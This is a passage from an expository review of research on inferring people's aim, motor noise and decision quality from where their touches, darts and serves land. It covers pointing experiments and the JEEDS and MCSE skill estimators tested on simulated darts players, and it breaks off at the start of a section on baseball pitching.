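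### Where to aim

A person who aims at the center of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one by accident. Aiming farther away avoids this, but too large a shift means missing the green circle as well. The best compromise has a simple formula if we replace the circles with strips. Suppose a touch earns G points if it lands in a strip of width w and costs L points if it lands anywhere to the left of the strip. Moving the aim slightly to the right reduces the chance of landing beyond the left edge, which would forfeit G points and cost another L. It also raises the chance of landing beyond the right edge, which would forfeit G. At the best aim point the two effects balance:

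(G + L) × Normal(0; t, σ²) = G × Normal(w; t, σ²),

with positions measured from the left edge of the strip. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = w/2 + (σ²/w) ln(1 + L/G).

The term w/2 is the center of the strip, and the rest is the shift away from the penalty. The shift grows with the square of σ but only with the logarithm of the penalty. For a strip 18 mm wide, a reward of 100 points and σ = 4 mm, the best shift is 0.6 mm for a penalty of 100 and 1.6 mm for a penalty of 500. Doubling σ to 8 mm quadruples the shifts to 2.5 mm and 6.4 mm.

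An unsteady person also gains more from shifting. With a penalty of 500, the best shift raises average earnings from about 9 to about 46 points per touch if σ is 8 mm, but only from 91 to 94 if σ is 4 mm.

Participants in the real task shifted their aim as the payments changed, and each earned between 92% and 107% of what an ideal planner with the same scatter would expect to earn. A participant can exceed 100% by luck over a finite number of touches. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, by Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), likewise found that people aimed away from a penalty circle, whether it was above, below or to one side of the target circle.

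People also do well when they can choose how fast to move. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, made the value of a target fall steadily to zero over time, so moving slowly improved accuracy but reduced the reward for a hit. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal.

Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012), in *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, applied the same idea to whole reaches. Seven people earned two points for touching a strip on a screen and lost one, two or five points if the finger passed through an invisible obstacle halfway there. A wider detour changes the scatter of the finger at the obstacle and at the screen, so the researchers could not treat σ as a constant. They estimated from each person's reaches how the scatter depended on the detour, then calculated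 which detour would earn the most points. People came close to that detour in most conditions but not all.

The good results depend partly on the layout of the circles. Zhang and colleagues describe a later experiment with one reward circle and two penalty circles, in which participants did noticeably worse because the best aim point was inside a penalty circle. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports a similar failure in the timing of movements when the payoffs were asymmetric. People may therefore have been following a simple rule that happens to work in the original task, such as moving away from the penalty circle but staying inside the reward circle.

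### How the shift could mislead an observer

Suppose an observer sees only the landing points and does not know about the payments. In the strip example with σ = 4 mm and a penalty of 500, the touches form a Gaussian cloud centered 1.6 mm to the right of the middle. With the single-noise model, the observer would infer

R(x) = −(x − t)² / (2βσ²) + constant.

Every point in the strip pays the same, but this reward function peaks 1.6 mm from the center, as if the person preferred that spot. If the experimenter removed the penalty, the person would aim at the center again. If the person became steadier and σ fell to 2 mm, the best shift would shrink to 0.4 mm. In both cases, it would look to the observer as if the person's tastes had changed.

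Even if this observer knew the true payments and used them in place of R(x), the single-noise model would predict that touches inside the strip are spread evenly, because they all earn the same amount. It cannot explain why the touches gather around one point, or why that point moves when the penalty changes.

An observer who models execution noise can work backward from a shift of s to the size of the penalty:

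L = G × (exp(sw/σ²) − 1).

However, the estimate is only as accurate as the value of σ. For a shift of 1.6 mm, the correct σ of 4 mm gives the true penalty of 500 points, but a σ of 5 mm would give only about 215 points.

None of this has been tested on data. The 2003 experiment and those that followed compared each participant with an ideal planner that had the same scatter, and the researchers already knew what each landing point was worth. The results support including execution noise in V, but they don't measure how much worse a single-noise model would have done.

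### Less time to plan

People do not always have time to find the best aim point. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018), Schach, Gottwald and Braun limited planning time and measured the effect on scatter. Ten people held the handle of a robotic arm and reached for one of four circles, each 1 cm wide and 15 cm away. The centers were about 6.5 mm apart, so neighboring circles overlapped. On each trial, one circle lit up and the person had to start moving within a time limit. The movement always lasted 300 ms, and the handle's position at the end determined whether the person had hit the circle.

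In the slower condition, people had 300 ms to start. In the faster one, each person had their own limit of 190 to 220 ms, tight enough that they missed it on roughly a fifth of trials and had to repeat them.

The model of planning is a softmax with one addition. In the notation of the two-level model, the probability of choosing aim point t when circle w lights up is

P(t | w) = P(t) exp(λV(w, t)) / Z(w),

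where V(w, t) is the chance of hitting circle w from that aim point, given the person's execution noise, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The addition is P(t), which describes where the person tends to aim before knowing which circle it will be. If P(t) is the same for every aim point, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax.

Schach and colleagues derive this rule from a trade-off. The person maximizes their average chance of a hit minus a penalty for planning, which is 1/λ times the information that planning uses. This information is how much the aim point reveals about which circle lit up. Someone who always aimed at the same place would use 0 bits, and someone with a distinct aim point for each of four equally likely circles would use 2 bits. When λ is high, the penalty per bit is small, so the person can plan precisely.

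The researchers measured execution noise in calibration trials, in which each person made 100 reaches to each circle on its own, with a full second to start each reach. Movement time was the same in the main task, so they attributed the additional scatter there to planning.

As the model predicts, people with less time to plan made more scattered movements and hit fewer circles. Reaction times averaged 154 ms in the faster condition and 202 ms in the slower one, and the movements carried 1.42 and 1.56 bits of information about the circle, respectively. The hand's peak speed was also about 4% higher in the faster condition, which could have added signal-dependent noise. But the difference in scatter remained when the researchers compared only movements with similar peak speeds, so planning is the more likely explanation.

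Schach and colleagues then calculated the best possible hit rate for each amount of information, with and without execution noise. People performed just below the limit that included their own execution noise, and far below the limit that left it out. The two limits differ because neighboring circles overlap. A person with a perfectly steady hand could hit two circles by aiming at the small area they share. They would only need to know which pair contained the lit circle, so 1 bit would be enough for a perfect score. With a realistic amount of execution noise, many of those touches would miss, so the best strategy requires more precise aiming, and reaching the maximum score takes about 1.7 bits.

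An observer who ignored execution noise would therefore conclude that these people had planned badly. When the noise is accounted for, their average efficiency was above 92%. Efficiency here is their improvement over no planning, as a share of the greatest improvement possible with the same amount of information.

The researchers also made some circles more likely than others. People's reaches scattered less for frequent circles than for rare ones, as the model predicts, and overall people used less information than when the circles were equally likely, with about the same hit rate. The estimates of λ did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which is weak evidence that an estimate of λ can be carried from one situation to another. With ten people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the estimates were approximate because the formula gives an exact λ only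 for someone who performs exactly at the limit.

Almost all the decision noise in this experiment was in the choice of aim point within or near the correct circle. When Schach and colleagues recorded only which circle each reach was directed at, the reaches carried 1.91 and 1.95 bits out of a possible 2. With a two-level model that allowed only four aim points, one for each circle, they would have found hardly any decision noise and counted the effect of hurried planning as execution noise. Their comparison shows that execution noise belongs in the model, but they did not fit a single-noise model or try to infer what people wanted, which was to hit the lit circle.

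### Predicting reaches from clicks

Another way to separate the two noises is to measure decisions in a task that needs no precise movement. Chen, Mohr and Galea did this in *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* (2017). Twenty-four people tried to discover hidden paths by sliding a finger across a desk to a line 15 cm away. The sideways position x of a path at depth y followed the formula

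x = dy + c sin(πy),

where d sets the direction and c the curvature. People had 25 attempts at each of 24 hidden paths. After each attempt they saw a score of

50 × (1 − ½ |error in d| − ½ |error in c|),

or zero if this was negative. The researchers showed half of the scores as losses, from −50 up to 0, but this made no significant difference to how people learned.

The matching decision task used a grid of 21 by 21 cells. Each cell stood for one combination of d and c, and clicking it produced a score by the same formula as in the reaching task. After 25 attempts, participants were averaging almost 50 points per target on the grid, but only 41 when reaching.

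After every score, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each cell is the hidden one. It then selects the next cell with a softmax. Chen and colleagues set the softmax parameter to the value that earned the most points, whereas the two-level model would fit it to each person. They fitted only the person's uncertainty about how a score relates to the distance from the hidden cell. People with high uncertainty learn less from each score and take longer to find the target. The model therefore resembles the two-level model, in which people differ in how well they use evidence.

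To predict the reaching task, the researchers kept each person's uncertainty from the grid and added that person's execution noise, measured from traced paths. Errors in those traces averaged 0.10 in direction and 0.12 in curvature, on scales from −1 to 1. Without being fitted to the reaching data, the model explained on average 63% of the variance in people's learning curves. The figure rose to 76% when four people who had hardly tried any curved paths were excluded.

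For the remaining 20 people, the mean squared error of the predicted learning curves was 11.3 when the model used each person's own motor noise and uncertainty parameter. It rose to 20.4 when Chen and colleagues replaced each person's motor noise with the group average, and to 26.9 when they did the same with the uncertainty parameter. They did not compare this model with a single-noise model or with one that had no motor noise. These results show that it helps to know how noisy a particular person is, but not that the two noises need separate terms.

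A second experiment supports the separation more directly. Six new people did the grid task, but before calculating the score, the computer secretly added errors to the cells they clicked. The size of the errors matched each person's motor noise. Their learning curves on the grid now closely resembled their curves in the reaching task.

Execution noise can also affect later decisions. If a person plans the right path but draws it badly, the low score seems to be evidence against the plan. In the reaching task, people with more motor noise learned more slowly, with a correlation of −0.47 between noise and learning rate. An observer who estimated decision quality from the reaches alone could easily blame this slow learning on poor reasoning.

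The model was less successful with curvature. It explained only 39% of the variation in how curvature errors fell over the attempts, and it overestimated how well people would do on strongly curved paths that started on one side and finished on the other. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring motor noise separately for each path. People may also be reluctant to try such unusual movements, in which case the decision part of the model is incomplete.

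### Do people know their own scatter?

The formula for the best shift contains σ, but earning nearly the maximum is poor evidence that people know σ. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person in the circle task who correctly judged the standard deviation of their touches but believed the touches were spread evenly over a disc. This person would still earn 97% of the maximum. Someone who believed their variance was a quarter of its true size would earn 96%. Only overestimating the variance reduced earnings substantially, to 74% for someone who believed it was four times its true size.

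To test people's knowledge more directly, Zhang and colleagues first had 18 people make 300 fast touches at a circle 1.4 cm wide, with 400 ms for each movement. The vertical standard deviation of their touches was typically 1.44 times the horizontal one. The participants then saw a series of rectangles, each paired with a circle, and chose the shape in each pair that they thought would be easier to hit. They did not touch the shapes at this stage, but they knew they would later try to hit eight of their chosen shapes for money.

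After each choice, the computer made the circle larger or smaller until the person had no preference between the circle and the rectangle. Someone who knows that their errors are mainly vertical should treat a tall rectangle as easier to hit than a wide one of the same size, so the tall one should match a larger circle. The overall size of the matching circles also depends on how much scatter the person assumes. Because both shapes offered the same prize, the choices depended only on which one seemed more likely to be hit, so attitudes to risk or a tendency to exaggerate small probabilities would not change them.

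Eight of the 18 people chose as if only the area of the shapes mattered, which amounts to assuming enormous scatter. The other ten took scatter into account, and most of them judged its overall size fairly well. But all ten underestimated how elongated it was, and eight of them made choices consistent with circular scatter.

More practice did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 12 new people made 600 practice touches, and two of them still chose by area. Nobody chose by area when people could try to hit each shape right after choosing it, but half of them then underestimated their variance, and most of those who had misjudged the shape of their scatter did not improve.

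People may not use the available information in the way the theory assumes. Ota and Maloney (2024, *Dissecting Bayes*) studied this using dots on a screen instead of people's own movements. They showed 17 participants samples of 5 or 30 dots from a Gaussian distribution. Participants could slide the whole sample up or down, and the computer then drew one more dot from the shifted distribution. The reward was higher the closer the new dot landed below a line near the top of the screen, up to 100 points. Beyond the line, the reward fell to 0 or −500, depending on the condition.

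The best strategy is to estimate the spread from all the dots. The lowest dots are as informative as the highest ones, because the distribution is symmetric. To see which dots people used, Ota and Maloney calculated how much each dot's position affected where people placed the sample. The dot nearest the line had two to three times as much influence as it should have, while the dots farthest from the line had almost none. A simple rule, in which the person moves the highest dot to a fixed height, fitted the choices much better than the best strategy.

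This rule leads people to take more risk when they have less information. The highest of 5 dots is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the center of the distribution, and the highest of 30 is about 2.0 above it. Lining up the highest dot therefore puts the center of a small sample closer to the line. Participants placed the small samples higher and incurred more penalties with them. On average, participants earned 83% of the maximum.

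In another part of the study, people also overestimated small and medium probabilities. Ota and Maloney calculated that, for a typical participant facing a penalty of 100 points in the circle task, this error would reduce expected earnings by only about 2% and barely change the best aim point. A more serious possibility is that people judge their own scatter by their worst misses, as they judged the samples by the highest dot. The experiment cannot settle this, because seeing all the dots at once is quite different from remembering one's own touches.

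### What a wrong self-model does to the estimates

Suppose a person's true standard deviation is σ but they believe it is b. In the strip example they will shift their aim by (b²/w) ln(1 + L/G). An observer who assumes that people know their own σ, and who uses the shift to infer how much the person dislikes the penalty, will get an estimate L′ that satisfies

1 + L′/G = (1 + L/G)^(b²/σ²).

The error is in the exponent, so it can be very large. If the person believes their variance is four times its true size, a penalty of 100 points looks to the observer like one of 1,500. If they believe it is a quarter of its true size, a penalty of 500 looks like one of about 57. The observer would conclude that the first person is terrified of losses and the second is reckless, though both value points in the same way.

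Mistakes about the shape of the scatter cause a similar problem. If someone's vertical standard deviation is 1.44 times their horizontal one, their best shift away from a penalty above or below the strip is about twice as large as their best shift away from one at the side. If they assume their scatter is round, they shift equally in both cases, so they seem to the observer to mind penalties at the side more.

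If the observer knows the payments and wants to estimate λ and σ, the difficulty takes another form, because the two-level likelihood uses the same σ for the spread of touches and in V. Suppose a person has σ = 4 mm but believes it is 8 mm, and the penalty is 500 points. Their touches have a standard deviation of 4 mm, but they aim 6.4 mm off center, which would be right only for a standard deviation of 8 mm. No single value of σ fits both the spread and the aim, so the fitted values must be a compromise, such as a σ that is too high or a lower λ that makes a poor aim point more probable. A low λ could explain why this person earns about 74 points per touch instead of 94, but it also implies that the aim varies from one touch to the next, whereas this person makes the same mistake every time. The observer can look for this constant error in the landing points.

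Someone who mistakenly believes that their σ is 2 mm is harder to detect. They aim only 1.2 mm from the best point and still earn about 93 points per touch, so they look like a good decision-maker with accurate self-knowledge. An observer can ignore the mistake when predicting earnings, but not when inferring what the person values, because it makes a penalty of 500 look like 57.

An observer could estimate b from people's judgments about which shapes are easier to hit, as in the choice task of Zhang and colleagues, rather than infer it from the landing points. But those judgments changed once people received feedback on their attempts, so the observer would need to measure b under the same feedback as in the main task.

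## Simulated darts: estimating aim and accuracy together

In the pointing experiments, researchers could measure a person's execution noise in separate trials with a known target. Someone watching a darts match sees the board and where each dart lands, but doesn't know where the player aimed. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera designed JEEDS to estimate both σ and λ from such data. They tested it on simulated players, whose true values they could compare with the estimates.

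The observer in these tests always knows what every point on the board is worth to the player. The simulations therefore show how well an observer can measure the two kinds of error when it does not have to infer the player's rewards.

*Execution Skill Estimation* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2018) introduced the problem and pointed out a case that has no solution. Its board was a line whose ends could be joined to form a loop. If a player aims at random, with every point on the loop equally likely, the darts land evenly around the loop whether the player's hand is steady or not, so the landing points contain no information about σ. An observer can estimate σ only by assuming something about how the player chooses where to aim.

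### Assuming that players aim well

The first method, Observed Reward (OR), assumes that the player always chooses the best target. For each candidate σ, the observer calculates the highest average score a player with that accuracy could earn on the boards used. The estimate is the σ whose highest average score matches the player's actual average, with interpolation between candidates.

When a player chooses poorly, this method attributes the lost points to motor noise and overestimates σ. Suppose that players who choose perfectly would average 1.8 points per throw with σ = 1 and 1.5 points with σ = 3. If a player with σ = 1 chooses badly and averages 1.5 points, the OR estimate of σ is 3.

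OR also ignores where the darts land. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2019), in *Bayesian Execution Skill Estimation*, introduced a method that uses the landing points, which they later named AXE (Action-based eXecution skill Estimation). The observer draws up a list of m targets that a competent player might choose. With probability β, the player aims at one of these, each equally likely. Otherwise the dart could land anywhere along the board's width W:

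P(x | σ) = β × (1/m) Σ Normal(x; t, σ²) + (1 − β)/W,

where the sum runs over the m targets. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate σ. For players who always chose the best target, a simpler version of the method, which assumed exactly that, needed only about a hundredth as many throws as OR to reach a good estimate.

AXE's weak point is β, a guess about the quality of the player's decisions that the observer must make in advance. In later tests on perfect decision-makers, the mean squared error in σ after 1,000 throws was 0.32 with β = 0.99 but 7.5 with β = 0.75. However, a high β did worse than β = 0.85 on some groups of players who chose badly.

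### How JEEDS works

JEEDS (Joint Estimation of Execution and Decision-making Skill) uses the two-level likelihood, so the observer doesn't have to fix either parameter in advance. The observer starts with a grid of hypotheses, each a pair of values for σ and λ. For a two-dimensional dartboard, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera used 33 values of each parameter and gave each of the 1,089 pairs the same initial probability. They spaced the values of λ logarithmically because a change from 1 to 2 affects choices far more than a change from 31 to 32.

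After each throw, the observer calculates the two-level likelihood of the landing point xₙ for every pair, using a grid of targets 5 mm apart. They then multiply each pair's previous probability by its likelihood:

P(σ, λ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(σ, λ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) × P(xₙ | σ, λ).

Finally, they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and use the result as the starting point for the next throw.

A grid of only four pairs is enough to show the effect. Suppose there are two targets on a line, a better one at 0 cm and a worse one at 6 cm, and the better one is worth 1 point more at any σ. The player has σ = 1 or σ = 3, and λ = 0 (random choice) or λ = 3 (the better target 95% of the time). The first dart lands at 5 cm. The probabilities of the four pairs, which all began at 25%, become:

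| | λ = 0 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 cm | 48% | 5% |
| σ = 3 cm | 32% | 15% |

The least likely explanation is a steady player who chooses well, because such a player would rarely land so far from the better target. To get a single estimate of σ, the observer averages the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. σ = 1 has a total probability of 53% and σ = 3 has 47%, so the estimate is about 1.9 cm. The observer could instead report the most probable value, but the average gave better estimates in earlier work.

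Storing a probability for every pair of σ and λ values takes a lot of memory, so Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also tried a method called MEEDS (Marginal Estimation of Execution and Decision-making Skill). It stores one list of probabilities for σ and another for λ, and uses each list to update the other. With 33 values of each parameter, MEEDS stores 66 probabilities instead of 1,089.

MEEDS achieves this saving by discarding information about how σ and λ are related. After the first dart, it gives the same totals as JEEDS, with a probability of 47% that σ = 3 and about 20% that λ = 3. If we then learn that the player chooses well, only the right-hand column of the JEEDS grid remains, and the probability that σ = 3 rises to 77%, because a good decision-maker who lands at 5 cm has probably missed. The two separate lists in MEEDS don't record this connection, so the probability stays at 47%.

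### How well the methods recover accuracy

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested the methods on three games:

- In 1D-Darts, the board is a line from −10 to 10, divided into bands worth 1 or 2 points. The bands change at random before every throw, and a dart that misses the board scores nothing.
- 2D-Darts uses a normal dartboard with a radius of 170 mm, but the values of the wedges and the bullseye change places before every throw.
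- In 201-Darts, the board is the standard one. The player starts with 201 points and must get to exactly zero in as few throws as possible, with the last dart in a double.

In 201-Darts, a throw's value depends on the position it leaves the player in, so its immediate score is a poor guide to that value. The observer therefore replaces V(t, σ) with the expected number of further throws if the player aims at t now and chooses perfectly from then on, treating fewer throws as better.

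The simulations used four types of player. The Rational player always chooses the best target for their accuracy. The Softmax player follows the choice rule that JEEDS assumes. The Flip player chooses the best target with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one at random. The Deceptive player gives up a fixed share of the best expected reward and aims as far from the best target as that loss allows, as someone might do to hide their ability. All of them know their own σ, which ranged from about 3 to 150 mm in the two-dimensional games. Each player threw 1,000 darts, and there were at least 1,200 players for every combination of type and game.

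The next table shows typical errors in σ after all the throws. Each is the square root of a mean squared error that Archibald and Nieves-Rivera report, so it has the same units as σ. The AXE results use β = 0.99, and the OR results for 201-Darts use a version that updates its estimate during each game.

| Game | Player | OR | AXE | MEEDS | JEEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-Darts (units of the line) | Rational | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
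| | Softmax | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| | Flip | 1.49 | 1.61 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| | Deceptive | 1.49 | 1.77 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2D-Darts (mm) | Rational | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| | Softmax | 26.5 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 5.7 |
| | Flip | 19.6 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 7.2 |
| | Deceptive | 25.9 | 48.3 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| 201-Darts (mm) | Rational | 15.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| | Softmax | 35.3 | 48.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| | Flip | 27.9 | 43.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
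| | Deceptive | 42.6 | 45.8 | 21.5 | 18.3 |

JEEDS offers little benefit for perfect decision-makers. OR and AXE were more accurate for these players in 1D-Darts, where they correctly assumed good aim from the first throw, while JEEDS had to infer it from the data. For all other players, JEEDS was the most accurate method in all three games, often by a wide margin. In 2D-Darts, its typical error for Softmax players was about 6 mm, compared with 26 mm or more for the other methods.

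JEEDS estimated the Flip player's σ to within about 7 mm in 2D-Darts, which is especially encouraging because this player does not follow a softmax. Errors were larger for the Deceptive player, typically 15 mm in 2D-Darts and 18 mm in 201-Darts. This player's poor choices are systematic, but a softmax can represent them only as random mistakes. People with a hidden motive, or with a fixed misconception about their own accuracy, might distort the estimates similarly.

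JEEDS even worked for Softmax players whose choices were close to random. Among players in 1D-Darts who earned less than a quarter of what good aim could add to random aim, its typical error was 0.39, compared with 1.7 for MEEDS and 2.3 for OR. This may seem to contradict the example of the loop, in which random aim made σ impossible to estimate. The likely explanation is that the later board has ends. If someone aims evenly between −10 and 10, the variance of their landing points is

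20²/12 + σ² = 33.3 + σ²,

so an observer who knows that players aim only at the board can estimate σ from how far the darts spill over its edges. A person whose possible targets are unknown would be much harder to measure.

The experiments clearly support estimating the two noises together, but they compare this approach only with MEEDS and with methods that assume nearly perfect choices. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera did not include a single-noise Boltzmann model. They also scored only the skill estimates, not the observer's guesses about the target of each throw, so the experiments don't test whether joint estimation improves intent inference.

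### Why decision noise is harder to recover

The estimates of λ were much less reliable than those of σ. To compare λ across players who use different choice rules, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera converted it into a rationality percentage,

(r_A − r_U) / (r_M − r_U),

where r_A is the expected reward of the targets the player chose, r_M is that of the best targets and r_U is the average over all targets. A perfect decision-maker scores 100%, and someone who aims at random scores 0%. The table gives the typical errors, in percentage points, again as square roots of the mean squared errors.

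| Player | 1D-Darts: JEEDS | 1D-Darts: MEEDS | 2D-Darts: JEEDS | 2D-Darts: MEEDS | 201-Darts: JEEDS | 201-Darts: MEEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 31 | 39 | 5 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| Softmax | 24 | 44 | 35 | 54 | 9 | 9 |
| Flip | 25 | 43 | 21 | 43 | 18 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 32 | 41 | 19 | 30 | 20 | 24 |

If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, always guessing 50% would give a typical error of 29 points. By that standard, several JEEDS results are poor. The error of 35 points for Softmax players in 2D-Darts is especially surprising because those players follow exactly the choice rule that JEEDS assumes.

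Execution noise is the main cause of error in the estimates of decision-making skill. For players with very little of it, the estimates were close to the true percentages. With somewhat more, the estimates could still be used to rank players roughly from worse to better decision-makers. They became very inaccurate in 2D-Darts once σ exceeded about 100 mm, and looked nearly random in 1D-Darts once σ was above about 5. Poor decision-making had no comparable effect on the estimates of σ.

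To see why execution noise hides decision noise, recall that V(t, σ) is an average of the reward over all the places a dart might land. A larger σ means averaging over a wider area, so good and bad targets become more alike. A wavy reward function shows how fast this happens. Suppose that the reward rises and falls smoothly between 1 and 2 points along an endless line, with a distance w from one peak to the next:

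R(x) = 1.5 + 0.5 cos(2πx/w).

Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the peaks where they are but shrinks the waves:

V(t, σ) = 1.5 + 0.5 exp(−2π²σ²/w²) cos(2πt/w).

With w = 4, the difference in V between the best and worst targets is 0.73 points for σ = 0.5, 0.29 points for σ = 1 and only 0.007 points for σ = 2.

The softmax depends on λ times this difference. At σ = 0.5, a player with λ = 1 is about twice as likely to aim at a peak as at a trough, and a player with λ = 10 is about 1,500 times as likely, so an observer could easily tell them apart. At σ = 2, the first player is only 0.7% more likely to aim at a peak than at a trough, and the second only 7%. Both choose almost at random, which makes them much harder to tell apart.

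The noise acts again when the darts land. The player with λ = 10 and σ = 2 aims slightly more often near the peaks, but the scatter of the throws smooths out most of that pattern too. The darts are only about 0.03% denser at the peaks than on average, and an observer would need around 100 million throws to detect this reliably.

A real board has edges, so aiming near them still lowers the expected score and V never becomes completely flat, but its fine detail disappears quickly as σ grows. *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)* (Füllgraf and Gemmer, 2024) calculates the expected score for every aim point on a standard dartboard. If a player's scatter is equal in all directions, the best target jumps from the treble 20 to the treble 19 when σ passes 1.6 cm, then moves in an arc toward the bullseye. For σ between 2 and 4 cm, aiming at the best target can score up to 6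 more points per three darts than always aiming at the bullseye, but this advantage almost vanishes by about 6 cm.

In 201-Darts, JEEDS estimated decision skill about equally well at all levels of execution noise by the end of the 1,000 throws, although with fewer than 100 throws, unsteady players were again harder to judge. A simple calculation suggests why this game is different. Suppose a player needs one particular double to finish, any other result leaves their score unchanged, and their best aim hits the double with probability p. They will need 1/p throws on average. If they aim once at a target with a smaller chance q of hitting the double, the expected cost is

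1 − q/p throws.

Aiming once at a target with half the best chance of success therefore adds half a throw on average, whether p is 20% or 2%. If the double were worth 1 point on a single throw, the same mistake would lose 0.1 points on average in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Because an unsteady player has to wait longer for a hit, each good attempt stays valuable, and V flattens much less than it would with a single throw.

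When V is flat, poor choices barely lower the player's score. In the example with σ = 2, perfect aim scores less than 0.004 points per throw more than random aim, so predicting this player's scores doesn't require knowing λ. But if the player practiced until σ fell to 0.5, λ would affect the scores a great deal, and the old throws would provide almost no information about it.

The flattening would also make rewards harder to infer. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera suggest, as future work, estimating the reward function of someone whose skills are already known. If we replaced the waves in the example with a constant reward of 1.5 points, V would change by less than 0.004 points anywhere for a player with σ = 2. That player would throw in nearly the same way, so an observer could hardly tell whether the player valued the peaks.

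### Accuracy that differs by direction or changes over time

JEEDS describes a player's accuracy with one number, so it can only represent errors that are equally large in every direction. Representing an elongated or tilted scatter would require two more numbers. With 33 values for each of the resulting four parameters, the grid of hypotheses would have more than a million entries.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald avoid this problem with Monte Carlo Skill Estimation (MCSE), which keeps a changing collection of guesses about the player. In their main tests, it used 1,000 guesses, each with values for all four parameters. Whenever the observer renewed the collection, 90% came from the old guesses and the rest were new random ones. The final estimate is a weighted average of the guesses.

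They compared the estimated and true distributions of execution error with the Jeffreys divergence. This adds together two Kullback–Leibler divergences, standard measures of how badly one distribution stands in for another, so that neither distribution has priority:

J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P).

The divergence is zero for a perfect estimate. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same center and standard deviations that differ by a factor of r, it equals ½(r² + 1/r²) − 1. It is about 1.1 when the standard deviation is wrong by a factor of 2, and about 9 when it is wrong by a factor of 4.5.

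Nieves-Rivera and Archibald simulated at least 4,000 players of each type in 2D-Darts, choosing each player's scatter at random. After 100 throws, the average divergence for MCSE was between 1 and 2 for every type. For JEEDS, it was about 9 for Rational players and between 12 and 15 for the others. JEEDS had 1,089 hypotheses, roughly as many as MCSE had guesses, so MCSE's lower divergence does not come from a larger search.

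Much of it comes from the shape of the scatter. Consider a player whose standard deviation is 10 mm in one direction and 100 mm in the other, with no correlation. The best circular estimate has a standard deviation of about 32 mm, and its divergence from the true distribution is still 8.1. JEEDS could not do better than that even with more throws. In the 14% of cases where the scatter was close to circular, both methods had an average divergence below 2, and MCSE was only slightly better.

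MCSE also performs better than JEEDS when accuracy changes. In one test, players switched abruptly between standard deviations of roughly 10 mm and roughly 140 mm, somewhere between the 33rd and 66th of 100 throws. JEEDS's error rose sharply and never fully came back down, probably because its update weights throws from before and after the change equally. MCSE recovered quickly, but it did less well when players moved steadily from one level to the other. Its divergence then rose above 5 and was still rising at the end, though it remained below that of JEEDS. Making the random changes to the guesses larger or smaller made little difference.

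All of these comparisons concern execution noise. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald did not report how well MCSE recovered λ. Describing the scatter more flexibly would not by itself prevent V from flattening.

### Where real players depart from the model

Both methods assume that a player's scatter is the same for every target. *Play Like the Pros?* (2020) found that the scatter of professional darts players, who practice throwing at particular parts of the board, depends on where they aim. An observer who fit a single σ to such a player would underestimate their accuracy on the targets they practice most, and might wrongly judge their preference for those targets to be a poor choice.

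Another assumption is that errors average to zero. This assumption is harmless if players know their own bias, because someone who always throws 1 cm to the left can aim 1 cm farther to the right. To find out whether real aims and landing points agree, an experimenter has to ask players where they are aiming. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) had each of eight college players pick the targets they considered best for four kinds of serve, and an assistant marked the targets on the court with tape. The players then hit 567 serves in total, including second serves after a fault.

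In 56 of the 64 combinations of player, target and first or second serve, the serves centered farther inside the service box than the tape, away from the line beside the target. The average shift in these cases was 0.37 m on first serves and 0.56 m on second serves, although the players had said they would aim at the same places on both. Sandholtz and colleagues suggest that players may have named ambitious targets to impress their coach and teammates, or that their practiced habits during a serve differ from what they can put into words.

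The researchers also calculated each player's best aim point from the player's scatter and a map of how often professionals win points from serves to each part of the box. In 56 of the 64 combinations, the taped target was clearly closer to the line than the best aim point. The center of the serves was clearly away from the best aim point, in any direction, in only 17 combinations. With an average of nine serves per combination, the experiment could have missed many smaller differences, and a map based on professionals may not suit college players. Still, an observer who assumed the players were aiming at the tape would rate their decisions as much worse than their serves suggest.

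## Baseball pitchers: inferring where a throw was aimed

A baseball pitcher, like a darts player, throws at a target, but an opponent stands next to it. The pitcher throws the ball past home plate, a slab in the ground 17 inches (43 cm) wide, and a batter beside the plate tries to hit it. Above the plate is the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle as wide as the plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. If the batter doesn't swing, a pitch through the zone is a strike and any other pitch is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, but four balls earn a walk, which lets the batter go to first base without having to hit the ball. Aiming at the middle of the zone is the surest way to get a strike, but pitches there are easy to hit, so pitchers often aim near the edges.

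Public data show where each pitch in Major League Baseball has crossed the plate since 2008. But the data don't explicitly record the pitcher's intent, as Douglas, Witt and colleagues point out in *Computing an Optimal Pitching Strategy in a Baseball At-Bat* (2021). A pitch that misses the strike zone by two inches could be a good throw aimed just outside it to tempt the batter, or a poor throw aimed at the middle.

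### Estimates based on what each location is worth

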